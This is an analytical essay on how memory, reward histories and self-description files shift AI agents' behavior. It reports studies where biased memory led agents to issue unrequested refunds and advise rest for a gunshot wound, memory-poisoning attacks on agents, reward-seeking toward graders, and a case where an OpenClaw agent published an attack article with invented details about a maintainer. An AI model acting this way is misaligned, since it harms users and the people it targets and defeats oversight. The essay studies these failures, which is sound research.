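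In one case, a customer asks about the exchange policy. The agent's memory contains records in which refunds succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time. The agent refunds the customer's latest order, although the customer never asked for that. In a medical case, the memory contains complaints from people whom the agent had sent to hospital for what turned out to be panic attacks or trapped gas. When a user reports being shot, Gemini-2.5-Pro recommends rest, deep breathing and water. Claude Sonnet 4, given a gunshot case, tells the user to call emergency services and explains that a real emergency must override satisfaction scores.

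Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, chose the highly rated action over the appropriate one in more than 60% of cases. None behaved unsafely when the memory was empty.

The researchers wrote all 40 sets of experiences by hand, so this is an insertion experiment. It shows how models respond to a biased record, but not how often an agent's own work would produce one. The researchers suggest this could happen in medicine, because patients who suffer serious harm after bad advice may never leave a rating, so the worst outcomes would be missing from the memory.

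The result is also only weak evidence that the memory gave the agents a new goal. In the customer service case, the prompt defined success by the satisfaction score with or without memory, and the agent justified its refund by writing, "My primary directive is to achieve a successful interaction." The agent learned from the past cases how to get a high score, and without them the same instruction did no visible harm.

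*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-case test of the same design on eleven newer models. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses across the models.

| Field | Without memory | With memory | Range with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 0–100% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 0–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 0–100% |
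| Finance | 1% | 32% | 0–60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory, so the effect is not inevitable. The other ten models gave unsafe responses in at least 90% of customer service cases with memory. Their sales results are harder to interpret because they gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of cases even without memory, which conflicts with the original finding of none. Perhaps the newer models treat the sales instructions differently, or perhaps the judging changed.

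The replication is useful because it covers newer models, but it isn't independent, since both studies came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several people worked on both. The replication also used prepared cases and did not repeat the coding experiment, which is the stronger evidence about memory that an agent distils for itself.

Shao and colleagues did run one simulation in which the memory built up from nothing. Qwen2.5-72B played both a customer service agent and its customers for 100 rounds. Another model rated each response, and the rating went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high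 ratings.

A single event could plausibly have this effect, because the agent's prompt listed the success rate of each action. If refunds had been rare until then, one high rating could have moved them to the top of the list. Another possible explanation, based on the log-odds model, is that behavior can change quickly near the crossover even when the evidence builds up slowly. The simulation had only ten test requests at each point, too few to tell which explanation is right. It is also hard to check how the ratings worked, because the rating instructions printed in the paper are for a sales scenario, in which the rater rewards a salesperson for lying.

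### Histories of reward

In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026, revised from an October 2025 paper), Han, Xiong and colleagues studied agents that see a record of their past choices and rewards. The title refers to a shift in which an agent stops acting as it was trained to and starts following whatever the recent feedback favors.

In the first experiment, an agent solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, at a cost of 0.2 units, or by running Python code, at a cost of 0.7. It practiced for up to five rounds on problems easy enough to solve without code, then was given a hard one. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and the use of code. With no practice, it used code on 57.3% of the hard problems and got 59.2% right. After five rounds, it used code on 17.2% and got 45.2% right. In GPT-4.1-mini, which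 had no such extra training, code use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

This might look like a change of values, as if the agent had come to care more about saving effort than about being right. But the prompt told the agent to maximise its reward, and that instruction never changed. Let R be the reward for a correct answer, and let p_T and p_D be the chances of answering correctly with the tool and by direct reasoning. The tool is worth its cost when

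R·p_T − 0.7 > R·p_D − 0.2

R(p_T − p_D) > 0.5

On an easy problem, p_D is close to 1, so the tool can't increase the agent's net reward and the agent is right to skip it. The paper gives the reward for a hard problem as 5.0, which makes the tool worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. But the example prompt in the appendix, which contains a hard problem, gives the reward for a correct answer as 1.2. With that reward, the tool would have to raise the chance by about 42 percentage points.

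Accuracy fell by 14 points while tool use fell by 40, which implies that the tool's real benefit was about 35 points per use if the lost tool use explains the whole decline. In that case, an agent that expected 5.0 would be wrong to give up the tool, but an agent that expected 1.2 would be following its instructions correctly. The estimate is crude, partly because the agent's conversation also grew longer with each round, which could have hurt its accuracy in other ways.

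A learned shortcut therefore explains the result at least as well as a change of values. The agent had seen direct reasoning succeed several times and applied the same method to a problem where it often failed. But the training had rewarded tool use separately from correct answers, so the model may have acquired some preference for the tool itself. The experiment did not test which explanation was right. One way to do so would be to make the tool free, or to tell the agent how much a hard problem is worth. If the agent then went back to using the tool, that would mean its estimate of when the tool was worth using had changed, rather than its values.

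The second experiment put eight agents in a group. In each round, every agent decided whether to join a collective action, which the paper calls collusion. If enough agents joined, their capital grew by 20%. If too few did, those who had joined lost 20%. Agents could see what the others had done in earlier rounds.

When collusion required four of the eight agents to join, the untrained Qwen3-8B agents initially joined 76.8% of the time. Two methods of training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% and 35.7%. Over three rounds, collusion rose when two or four agents were required and fell, often almost to zero, when six or eight were required. In one group that had received the more effective training, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some of the agents that had held back at first cited the earlier result as their reason for joining.

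Han and colleagues take this as evidence that training against collusion is fragile, which seems right as a claim about behavior. But the example prompt describes an investment in a shared public pool and asks the agent to maximise its final capital, without ever mentioning collusion, so an agent that joins may not be breaking any rule it knows about. Collusion also fell at higher thresholds. If success had given the agents a preference for collusion, it is unclear why failure would remove it so quickly. The simpler explanation is that they learned whether others were likely to join and acted on that. In a further test, the required number of participants mattered more than the size of the reward, which also fits this explanation.

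### Curation compared with insertion

Inserting an entry requires a way to write to the memory store, while curation requires control over what happens to entries that already exist or would exist anyway. Developers have this control through the rules for keeping and summarising records. Users may have some of it through their ratings, even if they can't open the memory files. Insertion can introduce an idea with no basis in the agent's experience, while a program that only keeps or deletes records is limited to what really happened. A program that writes summaries is less limited because it can turn a few cases into a general rule.

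An inserted falsehood is usually easier to find than an omission. The firm that owns the bookkeeping agent can look for the audit mentioned in the planted note and discover that it never took place. But if the program has discarded most of the held invoices, every remaining record will pass the same check. To find the omission, someone would have to compare the store with a complete log of the agent's work, which may not exist.

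Automatic checks have a similar weakness. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) surveys systems that decide which memories to admit. One system checks whether a proposed memory has support in its source, and another compares memories by how well the agent performs with them on test tasks. The first check would admit all 60 payments. The second could catch the problem only if the test tasks included invoices the agent should hold back. SE-Agent's memory would have passed a test made up of ordinary software problems, because it improved the agent's results on them.

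When an agent curates its own memory, it is harder to say who changed its values. In the coding experiment, the agent's own model distilled the strategies, SE-Agent's designers had decided how it would distil them, and the researchers had chosen the problems it learned from. The agent then refused fewer harmful requests, though none of these parties had written an instruction to do so. The agent wrote the strategies, but that doesn't mean it chose this effect, or that its model would have approved of it if asked.

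Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, found that outsiders can also exploit this process by submitting correct but unrepresentative cases through ordinary conversation, which can lead an agent to write over-general rules into its own memory. The attack combines insertion with curation, because the outsider supplies the cases and the agent draws the conclusion. A record of who wrote each entry would list the agent as the author of the harmful rule, just as it would for a lesson from the agent's normal work.

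## Files that tell the agent who it is

Some of the lessons an agent draws from its work are about itself. After months of careful checking, the bookkeeping agent might write in its self-description file, "I never pay an invoice without opening the purchase order." When the agent writes this, the sentence describes its past behavior and can be checked against the payment records. The next morning, the program puts the sentence into the agent's context before any invoice arrives, and the sentence may become part of why the agent opens the purchase order.

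### Report or cause

One way to find out whether a file shapes the agent is to swap it. Let D be the text of the file and D′ an altered version, perhaps one that describes the agent as quick and trusting. Keep the weights θ, the instructions I and the other entries m the same, and compare

π_θ(a | I, o, m, D) with π_θ(a | I, o, m, D′)

across the whole range of invoices o. If the probabilities differ, the file helps to cause the agent's disposition. If they barely differ, the file only reports a character, correctly or not.

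Checking the file for accuracy can't replace this test. A file may accurately describe an agent as polite because the model learned politeness in training. In that case, the agent would be just as polite with a different file or no file.

An agent's description of itself can also become true because the agent reads it. Suppose an agent happens to give curt answers in its first few sessions and writes in its file that it is blunt. If reading the file makes the agent blunter, its later behavior will match the description, and a chance pattern from those early sessions could last for months.

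An OpenClaw agent receives SOUL.md at the start of every session, but it may not see the whole file. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw skips blank files and by default truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters. Unless the agent opens the file, text in the missing part can't influence it, although an owner reading the file on disk would see nothing wrong.

### Self-description as a constitution

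*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) sorts what can change in a long-running agent into five layers: pretraining, later training in safe and helpful behavior, self-description, memory, and any changes the agent makes to its own weights. Tallam argues that a person can write "I am patient" without becoming patient, and that this gap gives others time to object or to hold the person to account. But an agent that loads its self-description into every interaction may change as soon as someone edits the text. Tallam concludes that the description works more like a constitution than an aspiration. This also complicates accountability, because an agent that can edit the file can choose the self that will act later.

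The argument depends on the program loading the file into every interaction and on the file directly shaping what the agent does. OpenClaw ensures the first but can't guarantee the second, because the model's weights determine how much a self-description affects its behavior. Suppose the firm's owner writes in the file that the bookkeeping agent pays every invoice on sight, but training has made the model careful with money, so it keeps checking invoices before paying them. The program still loads the file every morning, but that line doesn't change what the agent does.

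Tallam accepts much of this. The paper notes that training often outweighs edits to the text, which is why a plain instruction doesn't usually override deeply trained safety behavior. A narrower claim seems right: a self-description can work like a constitution where training has left the matter open. Someone would have to show this separately for each trait, and perhaps for each sentence in the file.

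The comparison is also misleading about amendment. Constitutions are usually hard to change, but anyone who can write to SOUL.md can replace it in a single edit. Tallam offers a rough score for how much oversight each layer needs:

g = μc(1 − r)/(o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behavior, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe it. The constant ε, set at 0.05, prevents division by zero. For self-description, Tallam uses μ = 1.00, c = 0.50, r = 0.95 and o = 1.00, which gives a score of about 0.02. Memory scores 0.61 and changes to the weights score 0.90.

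Tallam acknowledges that these inputs are illustrative guesses. By this score, the layer that Tallam likens to a constitution needs the least oversight of the five, because people can read an edit and undo it. That conclusion depends on the high value of r, which describes how easily someone can restore the text. But restoring the text may not restore the agent, and it did so only partly in Tallam's small experiment.

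Tallam may also underestimate how much descriptions of themselves affect people. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran two experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants. Each participant rated twelve political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet, which secretly moved two of the answers to the opposite side of the scale. The experimenter then went over four answers with them, including the two altered ones. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, their views had moved towards the false answers by about 12 points more than on the unaltered questions. A week later, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Among accepted answers, the immediate shift was about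 10 points larger for participants who had to give reasons for the position than for those who only had to read it back. So a false description of a person's views can change those views. Participants caught the other half of the changes, especially when they held the original view strongly and confidently. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the same method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, unlike earlier work in Sweden. An agent that starts a session blank is less able than these participants to catch a false entry.

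### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the swap test on a live website. For one week, they put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment. A timer prompted each agent, usually every twenty minutes, for about 400 runs per agent.

One agent was a control with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Four others had a SOUL.md with a different personality, four had extra rules in AGENTS.md, and four ran on a different model. All the agents except those last four used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the control and the four agents with new personalities. The last two columns give the number of question marks and the number of phrases such as "I disagree" or "however," each as a percentage of the number of sentences.

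| Agent | What its SOUL.md asks for | Average words per message | Question marks | Phrases of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Rare, precise statements and no questions | 9.3 | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Mirror | Reflecting the tone and words of others | 84.3 | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| Control | Concise or thorough answers, as needed | 91.9 | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Contrarian | The view that no one else has voiced | 122.1 | 23.4% | 32.7% |
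| Explainer | Complete answers with context and examples | 261.5 | 6.2% | 10.6% |

The longest average is 28 times the shortest. The model, the site and the other files were the same, so the text of SOUL.md is the obvious cause. The result is fairly unsurprising, because the files contain almost direct instructions to produce these differences. According to Oracle's file, one precise sentence beats a paragraph, while according to Explainer's, every idea deserves full unpacking.

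The message that started each run told the control and the four personality agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality." All five received it, so it can't explain why they differed, but it may well have made the differences larger. Most owners presumably don't remind their agents of their personalities every twenty minutes, so the same files might have a weaker effect in ordinary use.

Each condition had only one agent, so the study can't show how much two agents with the same file would differ by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 9 words and 261, but it could easily explain the gap of less than eight words between Mirror and the control.

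The measures also cover style and choice of topic, but not what an agent would do if its aims conflicted. Contrarian's file forbids personal attacks and tells it to say so when another agent changes its mind. Those instructions are closer to values than message length is, but Wilson and colleagues did not measure whether Contrarian followed them.

OpenClaw also kept each agent's context going between the 400 runs, summarising the older material when the context filled up. An agent could therefore see many of its own earlier messages and continue in the same voice, much as the agents in Xiong and colleagues' study copied their stored outputs. The file probably set the voice at the beginning, but the study can't separate the file's continuing influence from the agent's imitation of itself. A cleaner design would erase the context between runs and keep only the files.

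The agents with extra rules seemed to ignore some of them. Two of these agents, Ghost and Sentinel, had a rule to prefer short responses, but they averaged 93.2 and 84.5 words per message. Maverick and Drifter, which didn't have this rule, averaged 89.0 and 66.2. Ghost also had a rule against joining new communities on the site without careful consideration, yet it took part in eleven, more than any other agent. With only one such agent, we can't rule out that Ghost would have written even more without the rules. But the rules had no visible effect in the intended direction, even though the message that started each run told these agents to follow them. The rules were in AGENTS.md, which Shapira and colleagues describe as the primary file governing how an OpenClaw agent behaves, so an owner can't tell how much an instruction will affect an agent from the importance of the file it is in.

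The group with different models shows how much behavior depends on the weights. With the same default SOUL.md, GPT-5.4 averaged 95.6 words per message, Qwen 3.6 Plus 144.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 190.9 and Claude Opus 4.7 215.9. The file calls for concise answers "when needed" and thorough ones "when it matters," so length depends on how each model interprets those conditions. GPT-5.4 also asked no questions, though its file had no rule against them. Oracle, whose file forbids questions, asked none either, so someone who saw only the messages couldn't tell whether the habit came from a file or from the model.

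None of the thirteen agents could edit its own SOUL.md. Wilson and colleagues withheld permission to prevent personality drift, which they say was documented in an earlier case involving an agent called MJ Rathbun.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts that began in February 2026. MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project required a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it. The project had also set this task aside to help beginners learn.

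The agent then researched Shambaugh's work and personal information and published an article attacking him. In extracts preserved by the AI Incident Database, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI agents, suggested that he felt threatened, and urged readers to judge code on its merits. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. In a second article, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Fight back." It later apologised.

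Records from GitHub, which hosts the project's code, show that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the article eight hours into this period. Shambaugh takes the pattern as good evidence that the agent was running by itself. But the pattern can't show what instructions the agent had received, and a person could have sent it a message at any point.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. They said they had set it up as a social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. They said they supervised it with replies of five to ten words, often telling it to respond without asking them, and had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. They also released a copy of the agent's SOUL.md.

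The released file opens with a description of the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" Its instructions are to have strong opinions (the default is only to have opinions), not to stand down when it is right, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and to champion free speech. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable for how ordinary it is. It contains no instruction to do harm and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

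The omissions from MJ Rathbun's file may matter as much as the additions. The default SOUL.md that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, from a version of OpenClaw released two months later, tells the agent to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Rathbun's file has neither instruction. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule," it tells the agent not to be an asshole and not to leak private material, and says everything else is fair game.

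The operator's copy of the file ends with an invitation that also appears in OpenClaw's default: "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." The agent posted its own version, which matches the operator's but lacks the last several lines. Shambaugh warns that the agent's post may be incomplete or inaccurate.

#### Did the file cause the article?

Shambaugh thinks it is easy to see how an agent with this file would write such an article. That is plausible, but before the file's release he had suggested that the default instructions to be helpful, have opinions and be resourceful might lead an agent to write the same article. He presented this as an unconfirmed possibility. If the same explanation fits both the default file and the combative one, it gives little reason to think the lines that differ caused the article.

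A swap test would be more informative. Someone could give many copies of an agent the same rejected code request, half with the default file and half with MJ Rathbun's, and compare how many in each group attack the maintainer. Nobody can repeat the original conditions exactly, because the operator switched between models from several providers and Shambaugh's posts do not identify the one that wrote the article. Switching models could also have changed the agent's manner without any edit to the file.

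If the agent attacked Shambaugh because it followed the instruction not to stand down, then the file's one real rule, not to be an asshole, failed to stop it. The model may have given the rule little weight, or it may have judged that exposing unfair treatment didn't break the rule. Either way, the file controlled the agent less than the word "constitution" suggests.

#### Who wrote the file?

Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations of the article.

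| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval | 75% | Long, error-filled research produced too fast for a person; the text has strong signs of AI writing; the operator says they didn't direct it |
| The operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous and could have sent messages throughout; they waited six days to come forward; the released file could be invented |
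| A person wrote it while pretending to be an AI agent, or prompted it in an ordinary chat | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack of this kind before; one study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook |

Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers two possible histories of the file. In one, the operator wrote the combative lines, and the article was a predictable result of carelessness. In the other, the agent rewrote the file bit by bit as it worked, which would be drift in the strict sense. Shambaugh doesn't give separate odds for the two. He thinks a mix is most likely, in which the operator supplied several lines and paid little attention while the agent added and edited others.

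Some evidence does suggest that the agent edited the file itself. The default file invites the agent to edit it, and many of the lines read like AI writing. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech first appeared or changed. They also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up other agents' views.

Other evidence suggests that the operator was the author. The file has "Your" for "You're" and misspells "amendment," mistakes that a person is more likely to make than a language model. The misspelling is in the free speech line, one of the two lines whose origin the operator couldn't explain. The file also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, so if the agent added that line, either it disobeyed or the operator missed or forgot the message. The operator also has a reason to play down their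 own part, because they are less to blame if the agent made itself hostile.

OpenClaw lets agents change the file themselves, but nobody has established that this happened in the case Shambaugh describes. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless cite him when they write that self-editing has produced "documented cases of personality drift and emergent hostile behavior." He documents the hostile behavior, but drift is only one of several explanations he considers.

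A dated history of the file could settle much of this by showing whether the combative lines were there from the start or were added later. Shambaugh asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator released only a single version. The history would also need to record who was responsible for each change, because an agent might add a line after its operator told it to. Even clear proof that the agent wrote the lines itself would not establish whether they gave it new goals or only a more aggressive manner.

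Wilson and colleagues suggest a more systematic study in which researchers would let agents edit SOUL.md and track how quickly the file changed and in what direction. The study would need several agents that start with the same file. With only one agent, researchers couldn't tell whether the file or the site tends to produce drift in that direction or whether the agent drifted at random.

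## Telling a changed goal from a changed belief or habit

The combative lines in MJ Rathbun's file could have given the agent a new goal, a more aggressive habit, or a new belief that the maintainer was treating it unfairly. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Good evidence can correct a false belief, but an agent with a different goal may accept the same evidence and act no differently.

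### What beliefs, goals and habits do

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, a belief's function is to represent the world accurately, while a desire's function is to make the world fit it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent believes that errors are rare and wants the accounts to be accurate. If it finds ten errors in one morning, it should revise its belief to fit what it found and correct the accounts to fit its desire.

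In the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition is too broad, because a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. In a better version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The woman doesn't look for new ways to stutter, so this version doesn't count her as wanting to. But it still has a counterexample, because a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may serve that way without wanting the fault. Some philosophers reply that producing action is the function of a desire but not of the player's belief.

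The following definitions for AI agents take the same approach.

- A **belief** is a state that represents how things are, responds to evidence and is available to whatever goals the agent has.
- A **goal** is a state that guides the agent's choices towards an outcome across changing circumstances and beliefs.
- A **habit** is a tendency to respond to a type of situation in a set way, whatever the agent currently believes about the results and however much it values them.

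An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it believes achieving it will serve another goal. Only final goals are part of its values. These definitions don't require feelings, so an agent that feels nothing could still have goals in this sense, even if some philosophers are right that it can't have desires because pleasure is essential to desire.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside a language model. They used a similar definition, in which a goal forms before the action, allows different means in different settings and lasts until the action is complete. They gave a coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. The combined output of 122 attention heads, components that draw information from earlier text, represented the next task before the model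 began it. When they copied this output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. So at least one model has internal states that specify what to do but not how to do it. But the prompt had supplied these tasks, and each took only a short stretch of code, so they differ greatly from values.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two tests that psychologists use to separate goal-directed actions from habits in animals. In contingency degradation, an animal that has learned to press a lever for food begins to receive the food whether or not it presses. In devaluation, an animal learns two actions that earn different rewards, then eats its fill of one reward. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it responds both to a change in what it causes and to a change in how much the animal values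 the result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) defines habits as links between a situation and a response that are mostly insensitive to both changes.

### Three edits with the same result

The same logic applies to the three copies of the bookkeeping agent. Suppose that opening a purchase order delays payment, which costs the firm 2. A missed error costs 100, and 5% of invoices contain one. Assume that a check always finds the error. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance of an error, L the weight it gives to a missed error and c the weight it gives to delay. The agent checks when

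pL > c

p > c/L

Before any edit, pL is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which exceeds 2, so the agent checks. It would stop checking only if it came to believe the error rate was below 2/100, or 2%.

Copy A reads the false note about the audit and lowers its estimate of the error rate to 1%. Copy B reads that missed errors matter little here and lowers their weight to 20. Copy C reads the twenty unchecked approvals and imitates them without weighing anything. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses an agent's decisions into its beliefs, its preferences and the mechanism that turns them into action, and the three edits match this division. All three copies now skip the check. Suppose someone then credibly tells each copy that the true error rate is 8%, and later that it is 50%. The table compares the loss each copy expects from skipping with the loss of 2 from checking.

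| Situation | Copy A (believes errors are rarer) | Copy B (gives errors less weight) | Copy C (imitates examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the edit | 1% × 100 = 1, skips | 5% × 20 = 1, skips | Skips |
| Learns that the rate is 8% | 8% × 100 = 8, checks | 8% × 20 = 1.6, skips | Skips |
| Learns that the rate is 50% | 50% × 100 = 50, checks | 50% × 20 = 10, checks | Skips |

At 8%, only copy A resumes checking, which shows that its belief had changed. Copies B and C still behave the same way. Their behavior differs at 50%, where errors are so common that even an agent that gives them little weight has reason to check.

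A single skipped check is not enough to tell whether an agent's goal, belief or habit has changed. A person's choice can also have several explanations. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained why someone had gone to one place to eat and not another. Their explanations included that the person didn't know one shop was open, falsely believed another was open, or simply preferred the place they went to.

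A series of choices can separate the explanations only if it varies something that would lead them to predict different choices. Suppose the tester had lowered the cost of checking instead of changing the error rate. Copies A and B both expect to lose 1 by skipping, so both would start checking once the cost fell below 1. No change in that cost could tell them apart, because the agent's choice depends on the product pL, and the two edits reduced pL by the same amount.

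With more steps, the tester could also find the exact error rate at which an agent switches. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the reverse procedure, in which an observer who knows an agent's values can infer its beliefs from the point where it switches between two treatments. Here the tester supplies the belief and learns about the values. Copy B would switch at 2/20, or 10%, but so would an agent that still weighted errors at 100 and had come to weight delay at 10. The tester learns only the ratio c/L from the switching point, so they can't tell whether an agent minds errors less or delay more.

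The tester could settle that by adding a third quantity, the fee the agent would pay for an outside service that checks invoices instantly. At an error rate of 8%, the agent that minds delay more would pay up to 8, while copy B would pay no more than 1.6.

### What the test takes for granted

The test works only if copy A accepts the correction. Suppose it trusts the audit note and gives the new message a weight of only 10%. When it is told that the rate is 8%, its estimate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. It expects to lose only 1.7 by skipping, so it keeps skipping. When it is told 50%, its estimate rises to 5.9% and it checks. Copy B does the same, so a false belief that the agent barely updates would look like a changed goal.

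Researchers studying people have had a similar problem. In earlier studies, participants ate one of two foods until they were full, and researchers assumed that those who kept working for that food were acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They tested 107 students using money instead of food, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most behaved in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responses were more likely among those who had misunderstood the change in value.

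One safeguard is to ask copy A for its estimate of the error rate. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that such answers are informative in capable models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas, which were screening for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 questions. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, in some cases with stated costs for each kind of mistake. The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number z, the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they used

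log odds of acting = α + β × (log odds of z)

where α and β depend on the question. The model switches where the log odds of z equal −α/β.

In the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some answers predicted the others well. A single stated probability was over 90% as good a predictor as all the other answers together. The strongest models also switched close to the point that the stated costs implied. The study included copy B's switching point of 10%. Checking a clean invoice wastes 2, while missing an error costs copy B 18 more than catching it, a ratio of 9 to 1 that gives a threshold of 1/(9 + 1). Weaker models were less consistent, and their switching points depended on whether the question described costs, a bet or a threshold.

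So capable models can make the comparison that the test requires. But the costs came from the prompt, so the study shows that models can apply weights they are given, not that they have their own. A model's beliefs also varied from run to run. In the two models Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model had just written. A tester should therefore ask for copy A's estimate in the same session as its decision, and repeat the test many times.

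An agent might also suspect that the correction is part of a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by changing a model's beliefs through fine-tuning. They tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training were trying to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates a model's output. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model with that goal acts just like one that follows the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore trained copies on invented documents in which the grader rewarded different behavior from what the developers intended.

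In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they stated that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's choice depended far more on its beliefs about the grader, which is good evidence that it had come to pursue the grader's approval. But this method changes the weights, so it can't show what a memory edit did to a model whose weights stay fixed. A tester who can change only the context has to rely on the agent believing what it reads.

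The conclusion about copy C is the least certain. The model might treat the twenty approvals as evidence that errors are rare, and so respond to the correction as copy A does. Or it might be alarmed enough to stop imitating the approvals when told that half of all invoices contain errors, and then copy C would look like copy B. The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent that gave missed errors a weight of 3 would expect to lose only 1.5 at an error rate of 50%, so it would keep skipping, and the tester would mistake its indifference for a habit.

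Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, argue that a test for habit should show that the situation controls the response, as well as that the response persists after the reward is devalued. They trained rats to make one response to one signal and a different response to another, with the same reward for both. The rats kept matching each response to its signal after the reward had lost its value. For the bookkeeping agent, a tester could change the format of the invoices while keeping the costs and error rate the same. If the agent is imitating examples, it should skip fewer checks as the invoices look less like the planted ones, whereas an indifferent agent should skip checks in any format.

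The test also assumes that the agent compares expected costs at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't establish this. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a way of acting. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behavior regardless. An agent that skips every check might have no goals, might want to skip checks for their own sake, or might hate skipping them and always choose what it likes least. Explanations of these kinds fit any series of results, and they are about as simple as an explanation can be, so a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them.

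The tester therefore has to assume something about how the agent turns beliefs and goals into choices. Smolin and Wilder's results make such an assumption reasonable for capable models, at least in simple decisions. Even so, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concludes that a competent agent's behavior only narrows its beliefs and future actions to a range of possibilities.

### Final and instrumental goals

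Copy B gives less weight to missed errors than before, but this doesn't yet show that its values have changed. It read a statement saying that missed errors matter little here. If its final goal is to serve the owner, it may have taken the statement as information about what the owner wants. In that case, avoiding errors was an instrumental goal, and a false belief lowered its priority.

To find out, the owner can apply the same method to this belief by telling copy B, credibly, that missed errors matter as much as ever. If copy B resumes checking, its final goal survived the edit. If it accepts that the owner cares about errors but still skips the check, the edit probably changed its values.

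*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a related test. If an agent changes its behavior once someone guarantees an outcome, it had been acting to bring that outcome about. Suppose an insurer promises to refund every loss from a missed error. An unedited agent that checks invoices to save the firm money should now stop. An agent that wants accurate accounts for their own sake should continue, but so would one that checks out of habit, which the tester has to rule out separately.

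Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval so that nobody modifies it and it can pursue some other goal later. Both models would respond the same way to news about what the grader rewards.

### When a belief changes what a goal covers

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, April 2025) argues that new beliefs can in effect change an agent's values. An agent's beliefs make up its model of the world, which governs how it pursues its goals. Most of what it learns will only make it more effective, but Herd writes that some new beliefs "will effectively change what we consider important."

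Herd's example is an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest to people. It thinks about what counts as a person, concludes that some animals or AIs do, and stores that conclusion. From then on, it applies its values very differently, although nobody has edited them.

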